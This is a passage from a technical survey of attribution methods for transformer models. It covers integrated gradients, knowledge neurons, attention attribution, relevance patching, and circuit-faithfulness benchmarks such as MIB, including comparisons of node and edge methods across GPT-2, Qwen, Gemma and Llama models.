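| Words and positions, without separate collection in each layer | 0.759 | 7.124 |

Combining the two improved both measures. On Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, the error fell by about 8 percent for multiple-choice questions and about 3 percent for next-token prediction. But the gain depends on how the researchers add up relevance. Their full method collects only positive contributions from each layer, so its final token scores no longer satisfy conservation. Without this step, the area under the curve drops below that of AttnLRP.

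The strong result for positions alone is also hard to interpret, because Bakish and colleagues take this relevance from the rotated queries and keys, which contain information about the words as well as their positions. The result shows that relevance passing through queries and keys is useful for ranking tokens, but not how much of the prediction depends on position itself.

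## Attribution to feed-forward neurons and attention weights

Integrated gradients can score the feed-forward neurons in a transformer layer and the attention weights between tokens. The method's best-known use within a layer is to search for neurons that hold individual facts.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons that BERT uses to complete factual sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They examined the feed-forward neurons at the masked position, where BERT must predict "Dublin". The model has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons each, so there are 36,864 candidates for each prompt.

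To score neuron $j$, they scale its activation from zero to its actual value $h_j$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_j = h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha h_j)}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha,$$

where $P(\alpha h_j)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $\alpha h_j$. A sum over 20 steps approximates the integral. This is IG-activations with a baseline of zero. Although the formula moves one neuron alone, the running time suggests that the researchers moved many at once. They report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, but moving every neuron separately would take more than six million gradient computations.

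A neuron can also score highly because it responds to grammar or word choice. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues compare different phrasings of the same fact:

1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words.
2. Score every neuron for each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 20 percent of the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass this threshold in more than a set share of the prompts.

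The share starts at 70 percent and changes in steps of five percentage points until the facts of a relation have between two and five neurons on average. The final average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore results from the procedure and doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation alone, these figures were 2.85 and 1.92.

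They then changed the activations of the selected neurons and measured the average relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Ranking method | Neurons set to zero | Activations doubled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Integrated gradients | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation alone | −1.47% | −1.27% |

A drop of 29 percent takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. The suppression test is not fully independent evidence, because the score already measures how the probability changes between an activation of zero and the actual activation. Doubling the activations is a better test because it takes them outside the range over which the method integrates. The neurons also responded to facts in web text that the researchers had not used to find them. Their average activation was 0.485 for texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 for texts selected only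 because they mentioned the first part.

### Objections to the knowledge-neuron thesis

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They tested how BERT chooses between singular words ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those") before a noun. The search identified the same neuron for 93 percent of the word pairs with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that", and another neuron for every pair with "these" or "those". The method localises a grammatical rule about as narrowly as a fact, and in the same upper layers. Finding a few high-scoring neurons is therefore not enough to show that they store a fact.

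Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several" and "both". But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode which words tend to occur together, and that this doesn't amount to knowledge.

They also object that the effects are small. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed BERT's choice in at most 5.2 percent of cases. For facts, they cite tests on other models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time. This is a stronger objection to editing than to attribution, because a neuron can contribute to an answer even if editing it doesn't change the answer.

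In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) keep part of the thesis but drop the assumption that each fact has its own fixed neurons. They searched separately for each phrasing of a fact and measured what share of the neurons recurred in at least two phrasings. In Llama 3 8B, 77 percent of facts fell below their consistency threshold with all three search methods. Erasing the neurons for one phrasing of such a fact had almost no effect on the other phrasings. The generalisation score was 0.04, compared with 0.30 for the more consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the score to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text.

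Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons are specific to a particular query, and that attention selects which of them to use. If so, the original method's filter is seriously flawed. It is based on the assumption that all phrasings of a fact share the same neurons, so it discards any neuron that matters for only one phrasing.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, repeated the search in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 small with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whereas facts with different relations had shared almost no neurons in BERT. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust information that attention has already supplied, and that integrated gradients does not distinguish neurons that influence an answer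 from neurons that store the fact.

The rise in probability doesn't prove the scores wrong, because a neuron that lowers the probability of the correct answer should get a negative score, and a ranking by absolute value would place it near the top. But the result shows that a neuron can rank highly without supplying the answer. The result covers one layer of one decoder, and Balogh leaves open whether it holds for BERT.

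### Integrating over the attention matrix

The knowledge-neuron method adapts an earlier technique for attention. In an attention head $h$, the matrix $A_h$ contains the weight $A_{h,ij}$ with which token $i$ attends to token $j$. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scale the matrices of all heads in a layer from zero to their actual values and compute

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha,$$

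where $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. They use 20 steps. At the start of the path, no token receives anything through attention in that layer. Only the endpoint is a state the model could produce, because a softmax always makes each token's attention weights add up to one.

The scores differ from the attention weights because they also depend on what the head carries. The head's output at token $i$ is $\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j A_{h,ij}\mathbf{v}_j$, where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, so

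$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{h,ij}} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathbf{o}_i}\cdot \mathbf{v}_j.$$

A large weight therefore gets a small score if the value vector has little effect on the output. In one example, BERT classified whether two sentences contradicted each other. The separator token received large attention weights but small scores, while the highest scores went to connections between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second.

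Summing the attention attribution scores over $j$ gives the score that IG-activations would assign to the head's output at token $i$ with a baseline of zero for all head outputs in the layer. Attention attribution thus divides a head's contribution among the tokens it reads from. It gives no separate score to the queries and keys that set the attention weights.

To rank whole heads, Hao and colleagues took the highest score in each head's matrix and averaged it over 200 examples. They then removed heads from BERT, starting with the lowest-ranked. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the model reached about 60 percent accuracy with 10 percent of its heads remaining. With the same number of heads chosen by a single gradient at the actual attention weights, accuracy was about 40 percent, not far above chance for three classes.

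Integration may explain this advantage, but the two rankings also differ in other ways. The ranking that integrates gradients uses the probability of the correct label and the highest entry in each matrix, while the other uses the training loss and combines all the entries. Hao and colleagues describe the two methods only as competitive across four datasets. They also found that roughly the same heads mattered for three tasks that compare two sentences, while sentiment classification relied on different heads.

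### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to test which internal units give the smallest circuits. Their task is subject-verb agreement, with four sentence templates from Marks and colleagues. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence has a counterpart whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. The target output is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one.

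For each template, the researchers scored every unit on 300 training pairs, using IG-activations with 10 backward passes. They treated the same unit at two token positions as two separate units. The $k$ units with the highest scores form the circuit $C$. On 40 test pairs, they replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its mean and computed

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

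Here $m(C)$ is the average target output with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every unit has its mean activation. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. The researchers also did the reverse, replacing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should bring the ratio close to 0. (Circuit researchers call this second measure completeness, but it has nothing to do with the completeness of attribution scores.)

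The researchers compared neuron activations with the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, attention outputs, the residual stream and features from sparse autoencoders. The circuits needed were about 100 times smaller with neuron activations than with feed-forward outputs, even though only one matrix multiplication separates the two. They found a similar reduction in Gemma 2 2B, and the advantage also held in Gemma 2 9B.

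Circuit researchers had turned to sparse autoencoder features partly because neurons seemed to require very large circuits. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work had made this comparison using feed-forward outputs instead of neuron activations. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features, but the gap was much smaller.

The test replaces only one kind of unit at a time. When a neuron circuit is tested, every attention head stays intact, and the residual stream can carry information to the output without passing through any neuron. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means that the chosen neurons supply what all the feed-forward neurons together contribute to the task. It does not show that they could perform the task alone.

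### Why neurons give smaller circuits

Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the neurons' privileged basis: the nonlinearity fixes the neurons' axes, which makes useful features more likely to align with single neurons. The block's output has no such axes, and each neuron usually writes to many output coordinates.

Suppose one neuron with an activation of 1 causes the whole effect. It writes a vector with $d$ equal entries of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the target output is the projection of the block's output onto that vector. With a zero baseline, the neuron gets a score of 1, while each output coordinate gets $1/d$. In Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096, so recovering 90 percent of the effect takes one neuron or about 3,700 output coordinates. Real neurons don't write such even vectors, but any neuron that writes to many coordinates also spreads its effect across them.

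The distribution of scores supports this explanation. Neuron scores had a wider spread and more extreme values than scores for the other units, so it took fewer neurons to reach a given total. The top-scoring neurons also came from many layers, whereas the top feed-forward outputs came mostly from the last two layers.

A privileged basis allows small circuits but doesn't guarantee them. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B. After 2,000 training steps, the model handled 99.0 percent of sentence pairs correctly, but it took an estimated 555 neurons at the subject's position to account for at least half of its preference for the correct verb. By the end of training, 31 were enough, though accuracy had fallen slightly to 94.8 percent. The architecture did not change,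 so further training produced the smaller circuit.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs one for every step. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed it from layer-wise relevance propagation. Arora and colleagues developed the same method concurrently and applied it to single neurons. The score of unit $j$ is

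$$\mathrm{RelP}_j = \big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\mathrm{rep}}(x)}{\partial h_j},$$

where $m_{\mathrm{rep}}$ is the target output of a replacement model. This model gives the same output as the original on the input $x$ but has simpler gradients. In each nonlinear operation, it treats one factor as a constant, fixed at its value for $x$.

| Operation | Treated as constant | Path of the gradient |
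|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | The number that divides the vector | The vector itself |
| SiLU, $z\,\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z)$ | $z$ |
| Attention | The attention weights | The value vectors |
| Product in a gated feed-forward block | Nothing | Both factors, with the gradient halved |

The last row is the half rule. Let $g$ and $u$ be the two projections that a Llama neuron multiplies, with $g$ the one that passes through the nonlinearity. After the SiLU rule, the neuron's activation is $n = s\,g\,u$, where $s$ is a constant. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives

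$$g\cdot\frac{\partial n}{\partial g} + u\cdot\frac{\partial n}{\partial u} = s\,g\,u + s\,g\,u = 2n.$$

Using the full gradient would attribute twice the neuron's activation to the two factors together, and the total would double again at every gated block along a path. Halving the gradient gives each factor an attribution of $n/2$. Integrated gradients gives the same result if both factors start at zero and $s$ stays constant.

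Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule and a zero baseline, RelP satisfies completeness without any integration. The proof doesn't extend to a baseline from another sentence, because the constants come only from $x$ and would have different values for $x'$.

The RMSNorm rule fixes a problem with ordinary gradients, which is that the products of activation and gradient add up to zero just before a Llama model's final RMSNorm. The rule holds the divisor constant, so these products add up to the logit instead. This may partly explain why Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that some of RelP's largest improvements over a single ordinary gradient were in the residual stream.

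Under the attention rule, a neuron that affects the output only by changing where later heads attend has a RelP score of exactly zero. IG-activations can detect such an effect because its gradients also pass through the attention weights. RelP therefore measures what flows through the existing attention pattern, but not how the model computed that pattern.

### Circuits of about 200 neurons

In the subject-verb test on Llama 3.1 8B, RelP reached near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons, a very small fraction of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons the model has at every token position. Replacing the selected neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour that the feed-forward neurons supported. RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. It also improved circuits built from feed-forward outputs and from the residual stream, but not those from autoencoder features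 of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues ran these tests on the original model, so the simplified gradients affected only which units they chose.

Neurons kept their advantage when the researchers scored them without paired sentences, using only the original sentences and a baseline of zero. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients.

They also scored the connections between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. For this they used a version of RelP that measures only direct effects, by stopping gradients through the feed-forward blocks in between. It reached more than 80 percent faithfulness with about 100,000 connections and outperformed IG-inputs with 10 steps. Even a small set of neurons can therefore have far too many connections for a person to inspect.

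A second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is stronger evidence than a change in probability, because the model's answer changed. But the groups depended on human judgement, and changing the group labelled "state" left the top answer the same. *ADAG* (2026), a later system from the same researchers, automates the grouping and description of neurons.

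A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may also fail to explain why the neuron scored highly on a particular prompt. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate feed-forward blocks. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but across their full range of activations they responded to a wider mix of concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with close to 0 percent for the best-matching neuron.

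### Integrated gradients as a way of ranking neurons

Integrated gradients can select mostly the same neurons as RelP, even though RelP gets better results. Yao and colleagues compared RelP with eight-step IG-activations on Pythia-1B, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons in the researchers' final circuit, which also includes one attention head, were in the top 35 of both rankings. The circuit comparison slightly favours RelP, which had helped to select the candidates. Pythia's feed-forward blocks have no gates, so the comparison doesn't test the half rule.

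Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-70M. RelP and ten-step integrated gradients selected about equally faithful circuits of autoencoder features, but RelP selected more faithful circuits of neurons. It took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's behaviour, while about 100 autoencoder features explained most of it. The experiment follows Marks and colleagues' set-up, so its "neurons" are probably coordinates of the feed-forward outputs, the choice that Arora and colleagues criticise.

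These results suggest that integrated gradients is good at finding the few strongest neurons but less reliable further down the ranking. Errors there matter for circuits, because including a neuron that is ranked too low means including every neuron above it. The Llama experiment compared RelP only with a ten-step approximation of integrated gradients, so it can't show how much of the error comes from the method itself. The choice between neuron activations and feed-forward outputs had a much larger effect on circuit size.

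A ranking from either method is a list of candidates to test by intervention, which is how Yao and colleagues use RelP. Running both methods can still be informative. If a neuron ranks high with integrated gradients but low with RelP, one possible reason is that it changes where later heads attend. A researcher can test this by changing the neuron while holding the attention weights fixed.

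## Do internal scores predict the effect of changing components?

Attribution scores divide a change in the output among components, but researchers who look for circuits need to know which components they can replace without changing what the model does. If the scores help with this, the effect of replacing a component should be small when its score is low and large when its score is high.

### The replacement test

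The test uses pairs of inputs. One of the tasks that Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small is to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". The counterfactual input names another capital, such as Brasilia, and calls for "Brazil". The test has four steps:

1. Score every component on a set of training pairs and average the scores.
2. Keep the top-ranked share $k$ of the components as the circuit $C_k$.
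3. Run the model on the actual inputs, but give every component outside the circuit the activation it has on the counterfactual input.
4. Measure how much of the model's behaviour survives.

The measure is faithfulness, $f(C)$, the same ratio as for the neuron circuits above but with counterfactual activations instead of means. It is 0 for the model with every component replaced and 1 for the full model. The target output $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the counterfactual input. On the capitals task, GPT-2 small has an average $m$ of 6.12 on the actual inputs and −6.72 on the counterfactual ones. A circuit with an average $m$ of 3.55 has a faithfulness of $(3.55 + 6.72)/(6.12 + 6.72) = 0.80$. A circuit with no preference between the two countries still gets 0.52, so a value near 0.5 can mean that the circuit no longer favors the right answer.

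Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned this test into the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary",
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits,
- multiple-choice questions (MCQA) about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt, and
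- school science questions from the ARC dataset, in an easy and a challenging set.

Any single circuit size would be arbitrary, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. They differ because faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out components that suppress the right answer favours that answer more strongly than the full model does. This raises CPR but also moves the circuit's behaviour away from the model's. CPR is suited to finding components that help with a task, while CMD is better for explaining everything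 the model does on it.

Both areas use a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits larger than half the model make up half the score. If a ranking's circuits have zero faithfulness up to 50 percent of the model, and faithfulness then rises evenly to 1, its CPR is 0.25 and its CMD is 0.75, about what random rankings get. A ranking whose circuits fail completely up to 1 percent of the model and work perfectly from 2 percent onwards has a CMD of only about 0.014. Two rankings can therefore have similar CMDs even when the circuits small enough for a person to inspect differ greatly in faithfulness.

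### Nodes and edges

A node in these circuits is an attention head or a feed-forward block. An edge connects the output of one node to the input of a later one. Replacing a node's output affects every later component that receives it, while replacing the value passed along an edge directly changes the input to only one component.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the effect of replacing the edge from $u$ to $v$ with a single gradient:

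$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L(x),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the actual and the counterfactual input, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The node version uses the gradient at the node's own output.

To compare node circuits with edge circuits, Mueller and colleagues count each node as all the edges that leave it. A node circuit therefore reaches the edge limit quickly, which is at least part of the reason node methods score much worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues report an average CMD of 0.45 for nodes scored with one gradient and 0.41 for nodes scored with IG-inputs, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for edges.

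### Integrated gradients for edges

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to EAP because an edge can have a gradient of zero at the actual input and still matter. Their method, EAP-IG, is the edge form of IG-inputs. They compared EAP-IG with EAP and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Exact patching replaces each edge in a separate run.

The largest gains came on two tasks. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges, because EAP scored the nearly essential edge from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward block too low. In the other task, GPT-2 had to name the category of a word, such as "gems" for diamonds. With 2,000 edges, EAP's circuit recovered about half of the behaviour, while the circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence as its target recovered all of it.

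Integration did not help on indirect object identification. Circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the target was the logit difference, while those from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's scores always had a linear correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects of the edges, higher than EAP's. But its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the exact ranking. It did pick more of the right edges among roughly the top 50, which matter most for a small circuit.

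Much of the improvement may come from looking at the gradient somewhere other than the actual input, rather than from the integral itself. Hanna and colleagues also tried the plain average of two gradients, one at the actual input and one at the counterfactual. This matched or beat five-step EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement.

Their study also shows why researchers test circuits by replacement instead of comparing them with known ones. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90 percent of the nodes in a manually identified circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of zero. A circuit can include nearly all the right nodes and still fail because it lacks one essential connection.

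### Results across four models

Mueller and colleagues tested both ways of integrating, using five steps for each. IG-inputs blends the two inputs, and IG-activations blends the activations one layer at a time. The table gives both methods' CMD scores for edges, where lower is better.

| Task and model | Single gradient | IG-inputs | IG-activations | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
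| IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| MCQA, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| MCQA, Gemma 2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| MCQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| ARC easy, Gemma 2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
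| ARC easy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| ARC challenge, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

All three methods do far better than chance, so their scores carry information about the effect of changing components. Mueller and colleagues rank IG-inputs first on average over both metrics. On CMD, though, its lead over the single gradient is small (0.07 against 0.08 over the eleven rows) and comes mostly from one model and task, Qwen on indirect object identification.

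The order is different for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model. Arora and colleagues report averages of 0.08 for the single gradient, 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.16 for IG-activations, compared with 0.74 for random rankings. RelP also reached 0.08.

The benchmark also includes a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit, so they could check directly whether edges in the circuit rank above edges outside it. IG-activations, which did worst on Llama's science questions, scored highest here, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among the other methods, the single gradient scored 0.73 and IG-inputs 0.71, while random rankings scored 0.44.

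### Why integration does not always help

Integration corrects for saturation, so it can help only where the gradient at the actual input is misleading. On two of Llama's tasks, the single gradient already had a CMD of 0.01, so there was almost nothing to correct. A single gradient is more likely to be enough when the paired sentences are similar, because their activations are close together.

A better estimate of each component's own effect also doesn't guarantee a better circuit. Exact patching has no approximation error, yet its CMD for Qwen was 0.49 on indirect object identification and 0.36 on multiple choice, compared with 0.15 and 0.07 for the single gradient. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching suffered from having fewer examples, because it is so slow. A deeper limitation they point to is that exact patching replaces one edge at a time while the others stay intact,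 whereas the test replaces thousands at once. If two edges can stand in for each other, replacing both can change the output a lot even though replacing either one alone changes little.

This may help explain the poor results of IG-activations on Llama's science questions. IG-activations scores a layer while everything earlier in the model keeps its actual values, whereas the test replaces most of the model. But the benchmark does not isolate the cause, and IG-activations did well on most other tasks under the same conditions.

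The replacement value mattered at least as much as integration. When the single-gradient method scored edges against mean activations instead of counterfactual ones, its average CMD for Llama rose from 0.08 to 0.15. The test also uses counterfactual activations, so a method that scores components against them has an advantage.

### Conductance against IG-inputs

*Matryoshka Attribution* (September 2026) adds conductance to the benchmark, which originally left it out. Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs "technically mathematically incorrect" and conductance the correct version, because IG-inputs ignores any unevenness in how an activation changes along the path. But they report that the two methods strongly agree on the benchmark, and infer that activations change by roughly equal amounts at each step.

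The next table gives some of their CPR scores for nodes, averaged over twelve combinations of model and task in the validation data. Higher is better, and random rankings get about 0.25.

| Method | Gradients per pair | Average CPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single gradient | 1 | 0.46 |
| Conductance | 5 | 0.83 |
| IG-inputs | 5 | 0.82 |
| IG-inputs | 10 | 1.30 |
| IG-inputs | 30 | 1.29 |
| Expected gradients (one random point on the path) | 1 | 1.31 |
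| Learned mask | 1 | 2.06 |

Conductance and five-step IG-inputs have almost equal averages, but their individual results differ. For Llama, conductance scored 0.62 and IG-inputs 0.39 on indirect object identification, while conductance scored 0.26 and IG-inputs 0.48 on addition. The two formulas would give identical scores if every activation changed by the same amount at each step, so some activations must change unevenly. Both methods scored 0.25 on both of Qwen's tasks, so their averages are close partly because both did poorly on Qwen.

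The number of steps mattered far more than the choice of formula. Going from five to ten steps raised the average for IG-inputs from 0.82 to 1.30, and Qwen's score on indirect object identification from 0.25 to 1.37. For edges, the same change raised the average only from 1.56 to 1.61. Five steps were too few for nodes, so the original benchmark's node scores are lower than integrated gradients can achieve. The comparison with conductance also used five steps, so it does not show how the two methods would compare with a better approximation.

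Surprisingly, one random point per pair worked as well as ten fixed ones, possibly because important gradients lie close to the counterfactual input. The closest of five evenly spaced points is still a fifth of the path away from that input, while random points, averaged over many pairs, cover the whole path. This explanation is consistent with the two-gradient average of Hanna and colleagues, which includes the gradient at the counterfactual input, doing better than two-step EAP-IG, which omits it.

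### Learned masks

A mask gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its own activation and the counterfactual one. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the model can do the task with as few intact components as possible. This training optimizes the resulting ranking of components directly for the replacement test.

*Matryoshka Attribution* learns one score $s_j$ for each component. Every training step draws a random budget $k$ and sets the weights to

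$$\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k), \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = k,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to the budget. The same scores have to work for every budget, so they produce a single ranking with small circuits nested inside larger ones.

The method builds on integrated gradients. At the first step, all mask weights are equal, and the budget determines how far all activations are interpolated between their counterfactual and actual values. Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the expected first update is proportional to a form of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path, minus its average over all components. Later updates also depend on which other components the mask has already removed. A version without learning reached a CPR of 1.33 for nodes, about the same as ten-step IG-inputs,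 while the full method reached 2.06 with 500 backward passes.

In September 2026, the edge version led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that copied the model exactly would score 1. A CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favor the right answer several times as strongly as the model does, largely because they leave out components that work against it. The average distance of a curve from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of its average from 1, so their CMD must be at least about 4.6, which is much worse than random. The method is good at finding components that promote an answer, but its circuits are poor descriptions of how the model arrives at it.

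This comes from the training target, not from masks as such. Mueller and colleagues tested another mask method, uniform gradient sampling, which they trained to preserve the model's behaviour. On indirect object identification, it reached a CMD of 0.03 in both GPT-2 and Qwen, close to the integrated-gradients methods, but it did worse on multiple-choice questions in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.20. It needed too much memory to run on the larger models.

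Arora and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of CPR and propose a second measure, compactness. It measures how often the right answer still beats the counterfactual one, and it spaces circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count for more. Integrated gradients does better on this measure. For edges in the validation data, five-step IG-inputs averages 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the standard learned mask. Training the mask more often on small budgets raises its average to about 0.92.

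A learned mask also scores components over a whole dataset, and those scores have no fixed total. Integrated gradients can divide a single prediction among components, which the mask methods on this benchmark do not do.

### What completeness and linearity leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) raises a more general doubt. According to Arora and colleagues' summary of the result, a method that is both complete and linear may do no better than chance at predicting how a model responds to small changes to the actual input. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

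Conductance and layer integrated gradients have both properties at a full cut. A single hidden unit is enough to show the problem. Let the unit go from 0 to 1, and compare two possible versions of the later network:

$$G_1(h) = h, \qquad G_2(h) = \min(2h,\; 3 - 2h).$$

Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so conductance and layer integrated gradients give the unit a score of 1 in both networks. But lowering the unit from 1 to 0.9 reduces the first output to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.2, so the score can't be used to predict whether the output will rise or fall.

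The replacement test moves a component all the way to its counterfactual value. In the example, resetting the unit to 0 lowers both outputs by 1, exactly as the score predicts. The gradient at the actual input correctly predicts the direction of the small change's effect in both networks, but it wrongly predicts that the reset will raise the second network's output by 2.

When a cut has several units, completeness guarantees that their scores add up to the effect of resetting all of them, but not that the score for one unit or group matches the effect of resetting it alone. In the earlier product example $h_1 h_2$, with $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, conductance assigns one third of the output to $h_1$ and two thirds to $h_2$, although resetting either one removes the entire output.

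The theorem concerns what can happen across a broad class of functions, so it doesn't show that conductance fails on trained transformers, and the benchmark results are far better than guessing. But it does mean that completeness and linearity are no evidence that a score predicts the effects of interventions, so researchers have to test this for each use. The theorem doesn't apply to IG-inputs, which isn't complete, but this is no advantage because IG-inputs also gives the unit a score of 1 in both networks if the unit's activation changes at a constant rate.

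Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their learned masks because the masks are neither complete nor linear. Incompleteness is a weak defence, since adding a constant to every score would make any method incomplete. Their better argument is that mask training optimises for the task the researcher cares about, which is the remedy Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

### How far different methods agree

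The choice of attribution method matters more when methods rank components differently. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder, to recognise Alzheimer's disease from patient data. They applied six attribution methods to the last of its 22 layers: conductance, layer integrated gradients, gradient times activation, the activation alone, feature ablation and a gradient-based version of Shapley values. They describe the variation between methods as high and treat it as a reason to distrust any single one.

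Some of this variation is expected because the methods measure different things. For example, activation alone ignores the output, and ablation resets units without dividing up a total. But the methods should agree most at the last layer, since only a small classifier follows it. If that classifier were linear and every method used the same zero baseline and a logit as the target, the five methods other than activation alone would give identical scores. Disagreement among these five at the last layer must therefore come from the classifier's nonlinearity, different baselines or targets, or numerical error.

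Mamalakis and colleagues respond by training a network to produce a combined explanation, which must stay close to a weighted average of the six methods while scoring well on sparseness and on stability under small changes. A stable explanation can still be wrong about what happens when a unit changes, and the average has no clear meaning if the methods measure different things. The classifier also correctly diagnosed only 72 percent of the held-out patients from its own dataset, so even a perfect attribution would often explain a mistaken diagnosis.

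On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Arora and colleagues compared the node rankings of the weaker gradient methods with those of their learned mask. The rankings largely agreed about attention heads but clearly disagreed about feed-forward blocks. The stronger methods, including expected gradients and exact patching, produced rankings closer to the mask's. A researcher who has only a gradient score that takes little compute can therefore trust its ranking of attention heads more than its ranking of feed-forward blocks.

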